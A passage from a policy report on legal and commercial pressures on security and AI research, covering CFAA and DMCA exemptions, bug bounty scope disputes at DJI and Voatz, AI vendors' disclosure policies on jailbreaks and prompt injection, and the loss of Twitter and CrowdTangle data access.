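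The respondents were volunteers, so the 60% may overstate the fear. The question was also about what researchers might do, and it concerned reporting a flaw more than looking for one. A researcher who fears a company's lawyers can still do the work and then publish anonymously, publish without warning the company, or keep quiet. The first two options make the finding public, possibly before the company has a fix. The survey does not show how often researchers did each of these, or which law the respondents feared.

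*Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017), by Alexander Gamero-Garrido, Stefan Savage, Kirill Levchenko and Alex Snoeren, responded to the objection that the evidence for a chilling effect consisted of a few famous stories. The four computer scientists wrote to a range of companies asking for explicit permission to test their products, and looked at whether the answer depended on who asked. They also surveyed researchers, asking separately about general worries and actual legal threats. The letters are the more original half of the study because they measure how companies behave and do not rely on researchers' impressions. Even a refusal gives a researcher a clearer rule than no reply, which leaves them to guess whether testing is welcome. The survey has the same weakness as NTIA's, because researchers chose whether to answer.

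Both studies predate the 2022 policy, so neither can show whether it eased the fear.

Some of the famous cases did affect publication. In August 2008, three MIT students planned a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON about flaws in the Boston subway's fare cards. The transit authority sued under the CFAA, and a federal judge barred them from presenting. He provisionally accepted the theory that describing the flaws to an audience could violate the Act. Another judge lifted the order ten days later, after the conference had ended.

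### The reply that prosecutions are rare

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that the department "has never been interested" in prosecuting honest researchers. Lawyers in private practice largely agree. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* describes the 2022 policy as writing down a position that the department had long held informally. The leading CFAA cases also support this, since none of the defendants was looking for security flaws. Drew was accused of tormenting a child, Nosal of taking a former employer's data and Van Buren of selling information.

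Monaco's "never" is too strong, because in 2002 federal prosecutors in California won a conviction against Bret McDanel, who had emailed a company's customers to tell them about a flaw in its messaging service. McDanel was a former employee, so his motives were open to question. He had already served his 16-month sentence when the government admitted on appeal that it had misread the law and the court reversed the conviction.

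A cautious researcher may be acting sensibly even if such cases are very rare. In the earlier example, b is 10 and c is 4. If a conviction would be a hundred times as bad as the paper is good, L is 1,000 and the threshold falls to 6/1,010, so a chance of prosecution above about one in 170 is enough to stop the project. Few researchers could tell a risk of one in 170 from one in 10,000, particularly when the department kept its charging guidelines private. If the true risk has always been close to the lower figure, the law deterred people mainly because they could not see how prosecutors used it, and publishing the policy was the right remedy.

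The fear may partly explain the low number of prosecutions, since researchers who avoid the riskiest tests give prosecutors nothing to charge. The reply also does not cover civil suits and lawyers' letters, which make up most of the documented conflicts between companies and researchers.

### Section 1201 and its exemptions

Section 1201 of the DMCA forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress was thinking chiefly of films and music, but the software in a car or an insulin pump is also a copyrighted work. A researcher who breaks the encryption on such a device to look for flaws may violate section 1201 even if they own the device and copy nothing. A copyright owner can sue for between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Congress included an exception for security testing, but it requires the authorization of the computer's owner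 or operator.

In 2000 a music industry group invited the public to break its new system for marking digital recordings, and a team led by Edward Felten at Princeton University succeeded. In April 2001 the group warned Felten that publishing the method could lead to legal action under the DMCA. The team withdrew its paper from a workshop that month, went to court, and presented the work at another conference in August. The threat delayed the paper by four months but did not suppress it, though Felten had the support of a university and a team of lawyers.

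Congress also provided for temporary exemptions, which the Librarian of Congress grants every three years on the advice of the Copyright Office. The Office must consider whether the ban is likely to harm lawful uses of a type of work over the next three years. The factors that the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) lists include the ban's effects on scholarship and research and the effect of circumvention on the market for the works.

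Security researchers won their copyright exemption in 2015, as HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* recounts. The exemption was narrow at first and expanded in later rounds. Until 2021, it covered only research that did not violate the CFAA or any other law. A researcher who was unsure whether breaking a website's terms violated the CFAA therefore could not be sure the exemption applied. The Librarian of Congress removed that condition in 2021, the year the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren*, but warned that exempt research could still be illegal under other laws.

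### The refusal of an AI exemption in 2024

In the next round, researchers asked for an exemption to study the trustworthiness of generative AI systems, including bias and harmful output. The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) held a hearing on the request that April. The speakers included Cohen of HackerOne; Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; and representatives of copyright owners and of the organizations that license the digital locks on DVDs and Blu-ray discs.

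The Office refused that October because an exemption would not cure the harms the researchers described, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Those harms came largely from AI companies' power to suspend accounts or refuse access on their own platforms. An exemption would protect researchers from liability for bypassing access controls, but it would not oblige a company to keep them as customers. In Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, Suzanne Wilson, the Office's general counsel, said the decision was not a judgment on the research, which "simply was not within the scope of 1201".

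The Office also concluded that common techniques for testing AI models do not, on their own, violate section 1201, a point that supporters of the petition had asked it to clarify. Casey Ellis, the founder of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, told Security Magazine that companies had often used the DMCA against security researchers and that this discouraged research. He thought good-faith testers could now use the techniques the Office had named without fear of the DMCA. That goes a little further than the law does, because the Office's reasoning carries weight with judges but does not bind them, and it covers only the techniques it discussed. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that companies' disclosure policies also tend to exclude flaws unrelated to security, so it can happen that neither the law nor the company protects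 people who study those flaws.

### The round now under way

The next Section 1201 exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) records 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions, all filed by August 24, 2026. The petitioners for security research included the computer scientists Matt Blaze, Steven Bellovin and Michael Specter, and the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software. On October 28 the Office announced that it intended to recommend renewing every exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. Security researchers can therefore expect to keep theirs, but renewal doesn't change an exemption's wording, so the position of AI trustworthiness research would remain as it was after the 2024 decision.

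Another renewed exemption lets scholars at nonprofit universities break the digital locks on films and books for text and data mining. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the Office, replying to an association of publishers, confirmed that this covers compiling data sets to train AI. A university team could therefore use locked films to train a deepfake detector if it met the exemption's conditions, but a company could not.

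Petitioners also filed 25 requests for new or broader exemptions. The Office has grouped these and the contested medical exemption into ten classes, which include captioning, video games, and changing the software of smart televisions to stop them from tracking what people watch. Supporters have until December 7, 2026 to submit evidence, and opponents have until February 22, 2027. Supporters may then reply until March 22.

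The exemption for repairing medical devices shows how researchers could lose a similar exemption. Device makers and entertainment trade associations objected to its renewal, and the makers submitted sworn statements from executives about how they sell and protect their repair software. The Copyright Office decided that this new evidence cast doubt on the existing record, so the people who repair hospital machines must argue their case again from the start. The current exemption lasts until October 2027, which gives them a year's warning that it may end.

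## Bug bounties whose scope changes

Security researchers who rely on the copyright exemption know that it will last until October 2027, but they can't be sure how long a bug bounty's scope will last, because the company can usually change it by editing a web page.

### What scope authorizes

The disclosure policy of the Idaho Secretary of State, whose office oversees the state's elections, has a simple scope. Outsiders may test a short list of the office's websites, except for three subdomains. Any service not on the list is "not authorized for testing", and people who find flaws in a supplier's system should report them to the supplier.

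A bounty's scope determines both what researchers have permission to test and what the company will pay for, and companies use "out of scope" in both senses. Breaking into a server outside the scope is unauthorized and may be a crime under the CFAA. A researcher who reports an excluded kind of flaw, such as a chatbot's factual mistakes, may simply go unpaid, as long as the testing followed the rules.

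Organizations can also permit tests only on systems they have authority over. *Guide to Vulnerability Reporting*, which the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote for election offices, advises them to check that they have legal authority before they open a supplier's networks or devices to testing, and to list those systems as out of scope if the supplier refuses. A narrow scope may therefore reflect the limits of an organization's authority.

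A company that narrows its bounty's scope cannot revoke permission for tests already done. But the researcher may have to prove what the bounty page contained on the day of a test, and has to stop any tests still under way. Because companies pay only after the work is done, they can refuse the reward or attach conditions to it. Researchers who accidentally break a bounty's rules may also face legal risk, as Pfefferkorn (2020) warned in *The Importance of Protecting Good-Faith Security Research*, a few months before the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren*.

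### DJI sets its terms after the work

DJI, the Chinese maker of the Phantom drones, opened a bug bounty in late August 2017. *Drone-Maker DJI Wants You to Find Its Weak Spots* (Meyer, 2017) reported rewards of $100 to $30,000, depending on the severity of the flaw. The US Army had recently told its units to stop using DJI equipment, and hobbyists were already probing the company's products without permission. DJI announced the bounty in a one-page press release with no clear rules, according to CyberScoop's *How DJI fumbled its bug bounty program and created a PR nightmare*. SecurityWeek reported that researchers did not know where to look because DJI had not said which of its systems were in scope.

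Kevin Finisterre, a security researcher who specializes in drones, asked DJI whether the bounty covered its servers and got no answer for two weeks. On September 26 he found that DJI had left the keys to some of its cloud storage in public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. DJI replied the next day that the bounty covered security issues "in firmware, application and servers". sUAS News' *Don’t mess with bug bounty hunters, DJI full infrastructure compromise* (2017) printed the email with other extracts from Finisterre's account. He then spent several hours working out what the keys exposed and found passports, driver's licenses and flight logs, some of them from accounts with military or government addresses.

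After Finisterre sent in his report, a DJI employee told him that the servers were not in scope after all, according to Techdirt's *Drone-Maker DJI Offers Bug Bounty Program, Then Threatens Bug-Finder With The CFAA* (2017). But on September 28, DJI emailed him from the bounty's account to say he had won the top reward of $30,000. He heard nothing more for nearly a month, until DJI sent him a contract to sign before it would pay.

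Finisterre objected that DJI's contract gave him no protection against legal action, limited what he could say and put his right to work at risk. He worked for Department 13, which makes equipment for tracking and jamming drones, but said he had done this research independently. The lawyers he consulted also disliked the wording, and negotiating a better version would have cost him several thousand dollars. DJI's spokesman, Adam Lisberg, told CyberScoop that the company wanted to keep the option of not disclosing flaws, that it had offered Finisterre a variation on its usual terms, and that 12 other researchers had agreed to terms.

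During the dispute, DJI sent Finisterre an unsigned letter that accused him of hacking into a system outside the bounty and threatened him with the CFAA. He gave up the money and published his account on November 16. DJI published its first guidelines the same day, about eleven weeks after launching the bounty. In a statement, it called him a "hacker" and accused him of threatening the company when it would not accept his terms. Techdirt reported that anyone who wrote to the bounty's address now got a reply that rewards were no longer available, although the new guidelines included a reward structure.

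Most of this story comes from Finisterre, who had a quarrel with DJI and whose employer had a commercial interest in drones. But he published the email about the servers, which is the strongest evidence in the case. The weak point in his position is that he found the keys the evening before the email arrived, when no one had yet told him that the servers were in scope.

Economists call this a hold-up problem. One side has to invest before the two have agreed on terms, and the other can then demand more because the investment is worth little without its cooperation. In the earlier model, the researcher has already spent c, so almost any terms may look better than nothing. Finisterre could refuse because his findings were also worth publishing, but someone who had worked only for the reward would have had much less bargaining power. DJI could have avoided the problem by publishing its terms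 before anyone started work.

Finisterre's findings became public despite the dispute, and DJI might have kept them private if he had signed. The dispute probably did more harm by discouraging new research. Potential participants told CyberScoop that DJI's public statements had scared them off, though nobody counted how many. Katie Moussouris, who advises companies on bounties, said that many firms confuse a bounty with a penetration test, in which they hire a tester who works under a confidentiality agreement. Some AI labs also attach confidentiality clauses to their bounties.

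### Voatz rewrites its safe harbor

Unlike DJI, the voting company Voatz had written rules to change. In 2018 West Virginia became the first US state to let some voters, mostly military personnel and others overseas, vote through a phone app, which Voatz made. That year the company detected what it believed was an attempt to hack the live system. People familiar with the matter later told CNN that it may have been a student looking for security flaws (Collier, *FBI investigating if attempted 2018 voting app hack was linked to Michigan*).

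Voatz told West Virginia officials, and the state told the FBI, whose investigation became public in October 2019. In SearchSecurity's *Voatz disputes claims it was 'kicked off' HackerOne*, Voatz vice president Hilary Braseth said the law and the company's contract required it to inform the state because election systems are critical infrastructure. She objected to the common claim that Voatz had reported a researcher to the FBI.

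When a student tested Voatz, the company's bounty policy promised that it would treat conduct that followed the policy as authorized and would not start legal action over it. Soon after the case became public, Voatz changed the safe harbor to exclude what the student had done, according to *Response to Voatz's Supreme Court Amicus Brief* (Cable, Langevin, Ellis and colleagues, 2020). In a policy on its website, Voatz asks researchers to use its test versions and warns that it cannot guarantee safe harbor to anyone who tries to test live election systems.

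Voatz had good reasons for this restriction. During an election a company cannot easily tell a student from an intruder, and a careless test could interfere with voting. The new rule is also clearer. But anyone who read the page after the change would have thought the student had plainly broken the rules. The original promise also covered only legal action by Voatz itself. It did not bind the federal agents who investigated as a result of Voatz's report.

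In early 2020 Specter, Koppel and Weitzner, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined the Voatz app without the company's cooperation (*The Ballot is Busted Before the Blockchain*, 2020). They considered testing a running election server legally and ethically unacceptable, so they took the Android app that was publicly available on January 1, worked out from its code how it communicated with Voatz's server, and wrote their own server to replace it. They redirected all the app's traffic there, so that they never intentionally sent anything to Voatz.

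The researchers found that an attacker with full control of a voter's phone could see and change the vote. Someone who could only watch the network traffic might still learn the voter's choice, because the length of the encrypted message varied with it. But the researchers could not examine the real server, so they had to make assumptions about it. The traffic attack, for example, works fully only if the server does not pad the ballot options to equal length. They found no sign of padding but could not check.

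Voatz still had a bug bounty on HackerOne at the time, but the team decided not to use it. The bounty offered a separate version of the app, which might have differed from the one voters used and would have taken more work to decode. It provided no information about the server. Its scope also excluded attacks that require physical access to the phone or that intercept traffic between the phone and the server. The team judged that these exclusions would have ruled out all their attacks on the phone, as well as the one based on message length.

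The researchers feared retaliation, so they reported the flaws to CISA, which passed the findings to Voatz without identifying the researchers. A free law clinic run by Boston University for its own and MIT's students advised them. John Dugger, one of the law students involved, told Beyer (2020), for *Securing the Vote*, that the paper would not have come out without the clinic's help, and the researchers say the same in their acknowledgments. Tiffany Li, who taught at the clinic, pointed out that most students and early-career security researchers have no access to free lawyers.

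The paper came out on February 13, 2020. A county in Washington state dropped its plan to use the app that day, and West Virginia soon did the same. Voatz criticized the team's methods, but Trail of Bits, a security firm Voatz had hired, confirmed the findings. The threat of retaliation did not prevent publication, but it made the work slower and more dependent on lawyers, and the decision to avoid the real server left part of the system unexamined.

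HackerOne ended its partnership with Voatz in March, which Cable and colleagues describe as the first time it had removed a company from its platform. Voatz called the split a mutual and possibly temporary pause, and blamed pressure from a small group of researchers. HackerOne's statement to SearchSecurity supports Cable and colleagues' account, saying that "we decided to discontinue our partnership" and that Voatz's program had not met its standards.

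In September 2020, Voatz filed a Supreme Court brief in *Van Buren* arguing for a broad reading of the CFAA. It defended its report to the state by saying that the students (the brief mentions two) had not sought permission in advance. It also described the MIT work as unauthorized, although the team had tested only its own copy of the app against its own server.

Eleven days later, more than 70 security experts, companies and others replied with an open letter. The signers included Pfefferkorn, HackerOne co-founder Alex Rice and Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd. HackerOne and Bugcrowd earn money from bounties. Cable and colleagues argued that the public bounty had never required advance permission. They also warned that under the broad reading, violating any detail of a disclosure policy could be a crime, even when the company had authorized the testing. The Court's decision removed most of that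 danger, but companies could still report researchers to the police or refuse to pay them.

### The policies of 264 AI vendors

DJI and Voatz are well known because they behaved unusually badly, or at least because their disputes became public. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined scope more broadly in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, though only for companies that sell AI. They sampled 264 companies from product lists that the market research firm Gartner publishes in nine AI categories, and looked for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on bounty platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, in the standard file where websites list security contacts, and through search engines.

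Of the companies surveyed, 96 (36%) had no visible way to report a flaw. Another 40% ran a bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy without payment, and the remaining 21 companies offered little more than an email address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws. Among policies that mentioned them, 67% promised researchers some form of safe harbor, compared with 18% of the other policies. This is probably because companies with more developed security programs write longer policies.

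The researchers then recorded which AI flaws these policies included or excluded. The table shows a selection.

| Kind of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause errors) | 4 | 1 | 80% |
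| Prompt injection (planting instructions in what a model reads) | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The study's summary gives 17% for hallucination, but its counts work out to 14%. All these shares are based on small numbers, and they are shares of only the policies that mention a flaw. Only 3 of the 264 companies, about 1%, explicitly invited reports of jailbreaks. Companies agree most about flaws that resemble ordinary security problems, such as one customer accessing another's data, and disagree most about what a model writes.

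Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three profiles, one of which, "proactive", covers the 46 that tell researchers how to report AI flaws. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports and explain what qualifies. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, only add AI products or flaws to their existing lists, and 8, including OpenAI, send AI problems to a separate channel that pays nothing.

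The silent profile covers 115 companies that have a policy or a contact address but have not updated it for AI. These companies may still act on reports of AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run their own code, though its policy did not mention AI flaws. Researchers can find out whether a company will act only by sending in a report.

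The restrictive profile covers 103 companies, but only 7 of them explicitly refuse reports about AI. The other 96 have no reporting channel, and "restrictive" describes them poorly because many may be young firms that have not yet set up a process. The Brazilian bank Nubank, one of the 7, described reports about its language-model applications as "temporarily out of scope", so researchers have to guess when they can start.

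The researchers collected old versions of the policies from the Internet Archive and from the changelogs that bounty platforms keep. They found 205 AI-related changes by 46 companies between December 2018 and August 2025. In the earliest, the travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. Of all the changes, 38% added systems or kinds of flaw to the scope or clarified what was in it, and 19% added or clarified exclusions. Most of the rest concerned other parts of the policies, such as rewards and testing rules.

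Companies rarely changed their bug bounty policies before 2023. Seven did so that year, and at least twenty did in 2024, thirteen of which explicitly added AI flaws to what they accepted. More than fifteen made changes in the first eight months of 2025. Microsoft made the most changes of any company, mainly to how it judges flaws and how much it pays for them.

At least 20 of the 48 companies that mention AI changed their rules in 2024, so a researcher who picked one at random to study for the year would have had about a two in five chance of seeing its policy change. Most of those changes probably helped the research or did not affect it. Adding a list of eligible flaws makes a vague policy clearer, but it can also exclude a flaw that someone has spent months studying. The study does not show how much notice companies gave or what they did with reports already in progress. It also covers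 only public policies, so it misses private bounties and cannot show how companies judged reports.

### Why vendors exclude AI flaws

Companies that exclude AI flaws give reasons that make sense for a system designed to pay for repairs. In Piao and colleagues' sample, eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact and seven argued that the model was behaving as expected. Five objected that researchers could not reliably reproduce the problem, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch it. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that jailbreaks may be infeasible to prevent completely. OpenAI described model safety problems as "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

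These are weaker reasons for discouraging the research itself. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly recorded AI incidents that the study linked to these companies, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, which probably exaggerates the share of these problems. A company can decline to pay for a jailbreak and still allow people to test for it, but few policies make that distinction clear.

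Anthropic has gone furthest in treating jailbreaks as flaws it will pay people to find. It expanded its bounty to cover universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of forbidden request. It still bans jailbreaking without authorization, so a prompt that could earn a reward under the bounty may get a researcher suspended outside it.

### Wider and narrower scope in 2025 and 2026

Google set up a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025, with rewards of up to $30,000. It pays mainly for attacks that make a product take harmful actions or leak a user's data. Jailbreaks and objectionable output remained outside the scope, and Google asked people to report them through the product itself. The change gave researchers a clearer rule and more money for some flaws, but it did little for those who study model output.

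In December 2025 Microsoft announced that critical flaws affecting its online services would qualify for rewards by default, even when the faulty code belonged to another company or an open-source project. Researchers no longer had to check that a service was on a list before they could expect payment. But Microsoft cannot authorize tests of another company's servers, so researchers who trace a flaw to a supplier's system still need the supplier's consent to test it.

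In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems. It covers some abuses of AI agents, such as hiding text on a web page to take control of a user's agent, but not ordinary jailbreaks. Researchers could now earn a reward for reporting some problems that OpenAI had previously accepted only through unpaid channels.

Other bounties shrank because of a flood of AI-written reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, ended its cash rewards in January 2026 after complaining about worthless AI-generated submissions. His decision made research on curl less profitable (b falls in the earlier model) but no riskier (L is unchanged), because anyone can still run the tool on their own computer and look for flaws.

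*Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, by the security company Sophos, describes the problem from a vendor's side. (Mythos is an Anthropic model that finds software flaws on a large scale.) Since opening its public bounty in December 2017, Sophos has paid for 1,343 of the 7,091 reports it has received, or about one in five. It does not say how many of the unpaid reports were written by AI, and it admits that the share of valid reports was always fairly low. But a convincing fake can waste a lot of time. Sophos engineers recently spent part of a weekend trying to reproduce a flaw that turned out to be made up. The bounty platform Bugcrowd has tightened its limits on submissions and permanently banned accounts that submit speculative reports in bulk.

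Companies also have reason to distrust some accurate reports. In 2022 Sophos paid $20,000 to a pseudonymous researcher for a previously unknown flaw, and later found that attackers had been using it before the report arrived. The researcher claimed to be in Japan, but the device used to send the report appeared to be in China. Sophos does not have enough evidence to connect the researcher to the attacks.

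Sophos concludes that companies should keep adjusting their scope and rewards as their products and the threats change, and should require stronger proof before they look at a report. But bounties have traditionally told researchers to stop once they have basic evidence of a flaw, so that they do not go deeper into a company's systems or touch customers' data. A researcher who stops there may now have a genuine report rejected as unproven, while one who continues may go beyond what the company has authorized. Sophos acknowledges the conflict and suggests that companies rewrite their rules to give trusted researchers a controlled way to demonstrate the damage a flaw could do. Until a company does so, its researchers have to guess how much proof to gather.

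## Data and models withdrawn at short notice

The MIT team could reverse-engineer Voatz's app without the company's cooperation because they had a copy of it. Researchers who study social media posts or a commercial AI model rarely have a copy. The posts and the model stay on the company's servers, and scripts can access them only while the company provides an API.

Such a study can end even though the researcher has broken no rule. The company may raise the price beyond the project's budget, forbid some way of collecting or keeping the data, or retire the product. Nobody imposes a penalty, so L in the earlier model is close to zero, but the researcher still loses the expected gain b along with the c already spent. Short notice makes this worse, because a team that could have finished its data set with a year's warning may have only half of it after a week's. Studies that follow the same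 people or topics for years suffer most, because users delete posts in the meantime and researchers cannot completely fill the gap later.

### Twitter puts a price on its data

Twitter (now X) opened its API in 2006. In *Transparent and Accountable Platforms with Open APIs*, Bastos (2025) traces how the company's data policies made it an open resource for academic research. Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. On February 2, 2023, it announced that free access to the API would end on February 9 (Gizmodo, 2023). More than 83 organizations and 450 individuals objected, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research Urges Twitter to Keep API Free*.

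Twitter then moved the date to February 13 and promised a limited free tier but gave few details, as BetaNews' *Twitter reveals scant details of its controversial changes to API access* (2023) reported. Programs could use that tier to post tweets but not to read them, so it was useless for research. The company published its full prices only on March 29 and planned to apply them by the end of April. Some researchers kept their old access for longer. *The Interfaces Twitter Elections Dataset*, a Brazilian project, lost its access on July 24, before it had finished collecting reposts about the 2022 presidential election. Twitter had originally given seven days' notice, and the project kept its access for almost six months. The extra time helped data collection, but anyone who believed the first announcement would have rushed or given up.

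The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which had organized the protest, wrote another letter in April comparing the new prices with the old. Nieman Lab printed it in *Among all of his mistakes, don’t forget Elon Musk is singlehandedly crushing* (2023). Researchers had been able to buy the Decahose, a feed of one tweet in ten, for about $500 a month, according to ABC 17 News' *Academic researchers blast Twitter’s data paywall as ‘outrageously expensive’*. Sheila Dang, writing for Reuters in November 2023, put the free academic allowance at 10 million tweets a month, while Nieman Lab put it at 100 million.

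| Type of access | Price per month | Tweets per month |
|---|---|---|
| Academic API, until 2023 | free | 10 million or 100 million |
| Decahose, until 2023 | about $500 | about 1 billion |
| Basic plan, 2023 | $100 | 10,000 |
| Cheapest Enterprise plan, 2023 | $42,000 | about 0.3% of all tweets |
| Dearest Enterprise plan, 2023 | $210,000 | about 200 million |

Six months on the cheapest Enterprise plan would have cost $252,000. In May 2023 Twitter also told researchers who did not sign the new contract to delete the tweets they already had. Techdirt's *Twitter Demands Academics Who Won’t Pay $42k/Month Delete Any Twitter Data* (2023) quotes an email that gave them 30 days after their old agreement expired and asked for screenshots as proof. The contract had long contained a deletion clause, but former employees and academics told Techdirt that the company had used it only when it suspected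 misuse. Researchers who read the contract carefully in 2022 could therefore have known that this might happen, but they had no reason to expect it.

X has kept changing its prices. The basic plan rose to $200, and in 2026 the company replaced its flat plans with a charge for each post. Duong (2026), in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, found this change in X's developer terms of April 28. Blotato, which sells a posting tool, reports in *Twitter API Pricing* (2026) that X announced the end of the $5,000 plan on August 14 and began moving the remaining subscribers after September 1, giving them 18 days' notice. TweetScout's *What the X (Twitter) API Actually Costs in 2026* (2026) gives the new price as half a cent per post read. Small studies have become cheaper, since 10,000 posts now cost $50, half the 2023 price. X caps these plans at 3 million posts a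 month, which would cost $15,000.

X's October 2025 developer agreement lets the company modify or discontinue any feature without liability (X, 2025). X promises "reasonable advance notice" of price changes, which it may give by posting a note on its developer site. It can also require a customer to move to another plan, including the Enterprise plan, at any time. A grant budget based on today's price could therefore be wrong within weeks.

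### The researchers' own count

Before the new prices took effect, the Coalition asked researchers what they expected to lose. The researchers, who were trying to stop the change, predicted that it would jeopardize more than 250 projects and end at least 76 long-running efforts, such as dashboards and software for other researchers.

The Coalition ran a second survey in September 2023 at Reuters' request. The 167 academic and civil society researchers who responded reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled projects and 27 that had moved to another platform. Another 47 were still running, though some of those teams expected trouble getting fresh data. Most respondents who had cancelled or paused a study said the API changes were the reason.

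The Coalition's survey shows that Twitter's decision disrupted about a hundred projects, including one on child safety and several on disinformation. It does not show what share of Twitter research that was. The Coalition emailed the survey to its own members and several academic mailing lists, so nobody knows how many people saw it, and people who had lost a project had more reason to answer. Some of the stalled projects may have resumed later.

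Most of the reported damage came from a high price, which is a strict but clear rule. If Twitter had announced the same prices a year ahead, many of the 30 projects would probably have ended anyway, but their teams could have finished a data set first or chosen another source. The survey did not separate the effect of the price from that of the short notice.

Some projects changed but still produced papers, so counts of cancelled studies or publications don't show the change. For *Wellness Influencer Responses to COVID-19 Vaccines on Social Media*, researchers had planned to identify influencers from lists and follower networks. After February 2023 they had only the Decahose, which contains tweets but no separate information on accounts, so they reconstructed the network from 2019 retweets. They had also planned to filter out automated accounts with Botometer, a tool built at Indiana University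 that depended on Twitter's API.

Far more survey respondents planned to move to Reddit than to any other platform, with TikTok and YouTube next, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), an interview with Josephine Lukito of the University of Texas, who helped conduct the survey. Researchers who move still depend on a company. TikTok, for example, asks to see each project before it lets researchers use its API.

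### X's lawsuit and its new damages clause

In the same survey, 104 of the 167 respondents worried about legal action over their data or findings. That July, X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published critical reports about hate speech on the platform. X accused it of breaking the terms of service by scraping, which means collecting data from web pages with a program. Bond Benton, a professor who had published his own study of hate speech on Twitter, told Reuters that the suit signaled an "intrinsic liability in publicly disseminating findings". One survey respondent, who was studying how people discuss rape, moved the study to another platform, partly for fear of legal trouble and partly because data collected without the API might not be scientifically valid.

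A federal judge in California dismissed the suit on March 25, 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (Kolodny, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*). The survey ran while the case was pending, when fear was probably at its height, and nobody repeated it after the dismissal to see whether the fear had eased.

The ruling was also narrow. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Says X’s New Terms of Service Will Stifle Independent Research* (2024) explains that X lost because the only damage it could show came from the center's speech. A company that could show damage from the scraping itself might do better. X had already banned all scraping without its written consent in September 2023. From November 15, 2024, its terms also made anyone who broke them by viewing more than a million posts in 24 hours liable for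 $15,000, a clause the Institute linked to the lost case. According to ConductAtlas' *X Terms of Service*, the terms of October 9, 2026 still include this clause for users outside Europe.

Scraping 3 million posts in one day would thus expose a researcher to a claim for $45,000, three times what X now charges for the same number through its API. The clause makes L easier to estimate. A researcher who stays under a million posts a day avoids the fixed sum, though scraping is still banned. But it is hard to predict whether X would sue, or whether a court would enforce the sum, since US courts can refuse to enforce agreed damages that act as a penalty.

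### Meta closes CrowdTangle

Researchers who studied Facebook and Instagram relied mainly on CrowdTangle, a Meta tool for searching and tracking public posts, until Meta closed it on August 14, 2024. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) reports that the closure and X's paywall together interrupted many public-interest projects.

Meta had announced the closure in March, giving users five months to prepare, compared with the week Twitter first gave. But the tool closed less than three months before the US presidential election, so no one could use it to follow the campaign to its end. Meta offered a replacement, the Meta Content Library, which academics and nonprofit researchers could apply to use. The longer notice helped people finish old projects, but commercial news organizations could not use the replacement to start new ones.

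### Publication counts before and after

In *RIP Twitter API* (2024), Murtfeldt, Alterman and colleagues tried to measure how much research had used Twitter data. They searched eight databases for papers that mentioned Twitter close to words such as "data" or "API" in their titles, abstracts or keywords, and excluded surveys. This search could miss papers that mentioned Twitter data only in the main text. The team read at least 50 results from each database and found that 80% to 97% were relevant. In 2025 they repeated the work with another year of papers. The media researcher Fabio Giglietto gives the revised numbers in his notes on *RIP Twitter API*.

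| Version | Period searched | Studies found | Change in 2023 | Change in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 2006 to December 12, 2023 | 27,453 | −13% | not covered |
| October 2025 | 2006 to 2024 | 33,306 | +0.6% | −13% |

The first version showed a fall in 2023, but the second shows a fall of the same size in 2024 instead. The first search probably missed papers because it ended before the year did, and databases often add papers months after publication. The later date also makes more sense because papers published in 2023 mostly used data from before the paywall. The 2024 fall could still shrink if databases keep adding records, though the researchers allowed more time for this in the second version.

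The size of the loss depends on what would have happened otherwise. Until 2022 the number of studies had grown by a median of 25% a year. At that rate, a 2022 count of 100 would have reached 156 in 2024, but the actual count was about 88, a shortfall of 44%. However, a field can hardly grow that fast forever, and the COVID-19 pandemic had brought a wave of papers that would have subsided anyway. The 13% drop is measured from the 2022 count, so it may understate the effect on a field that had been growing.

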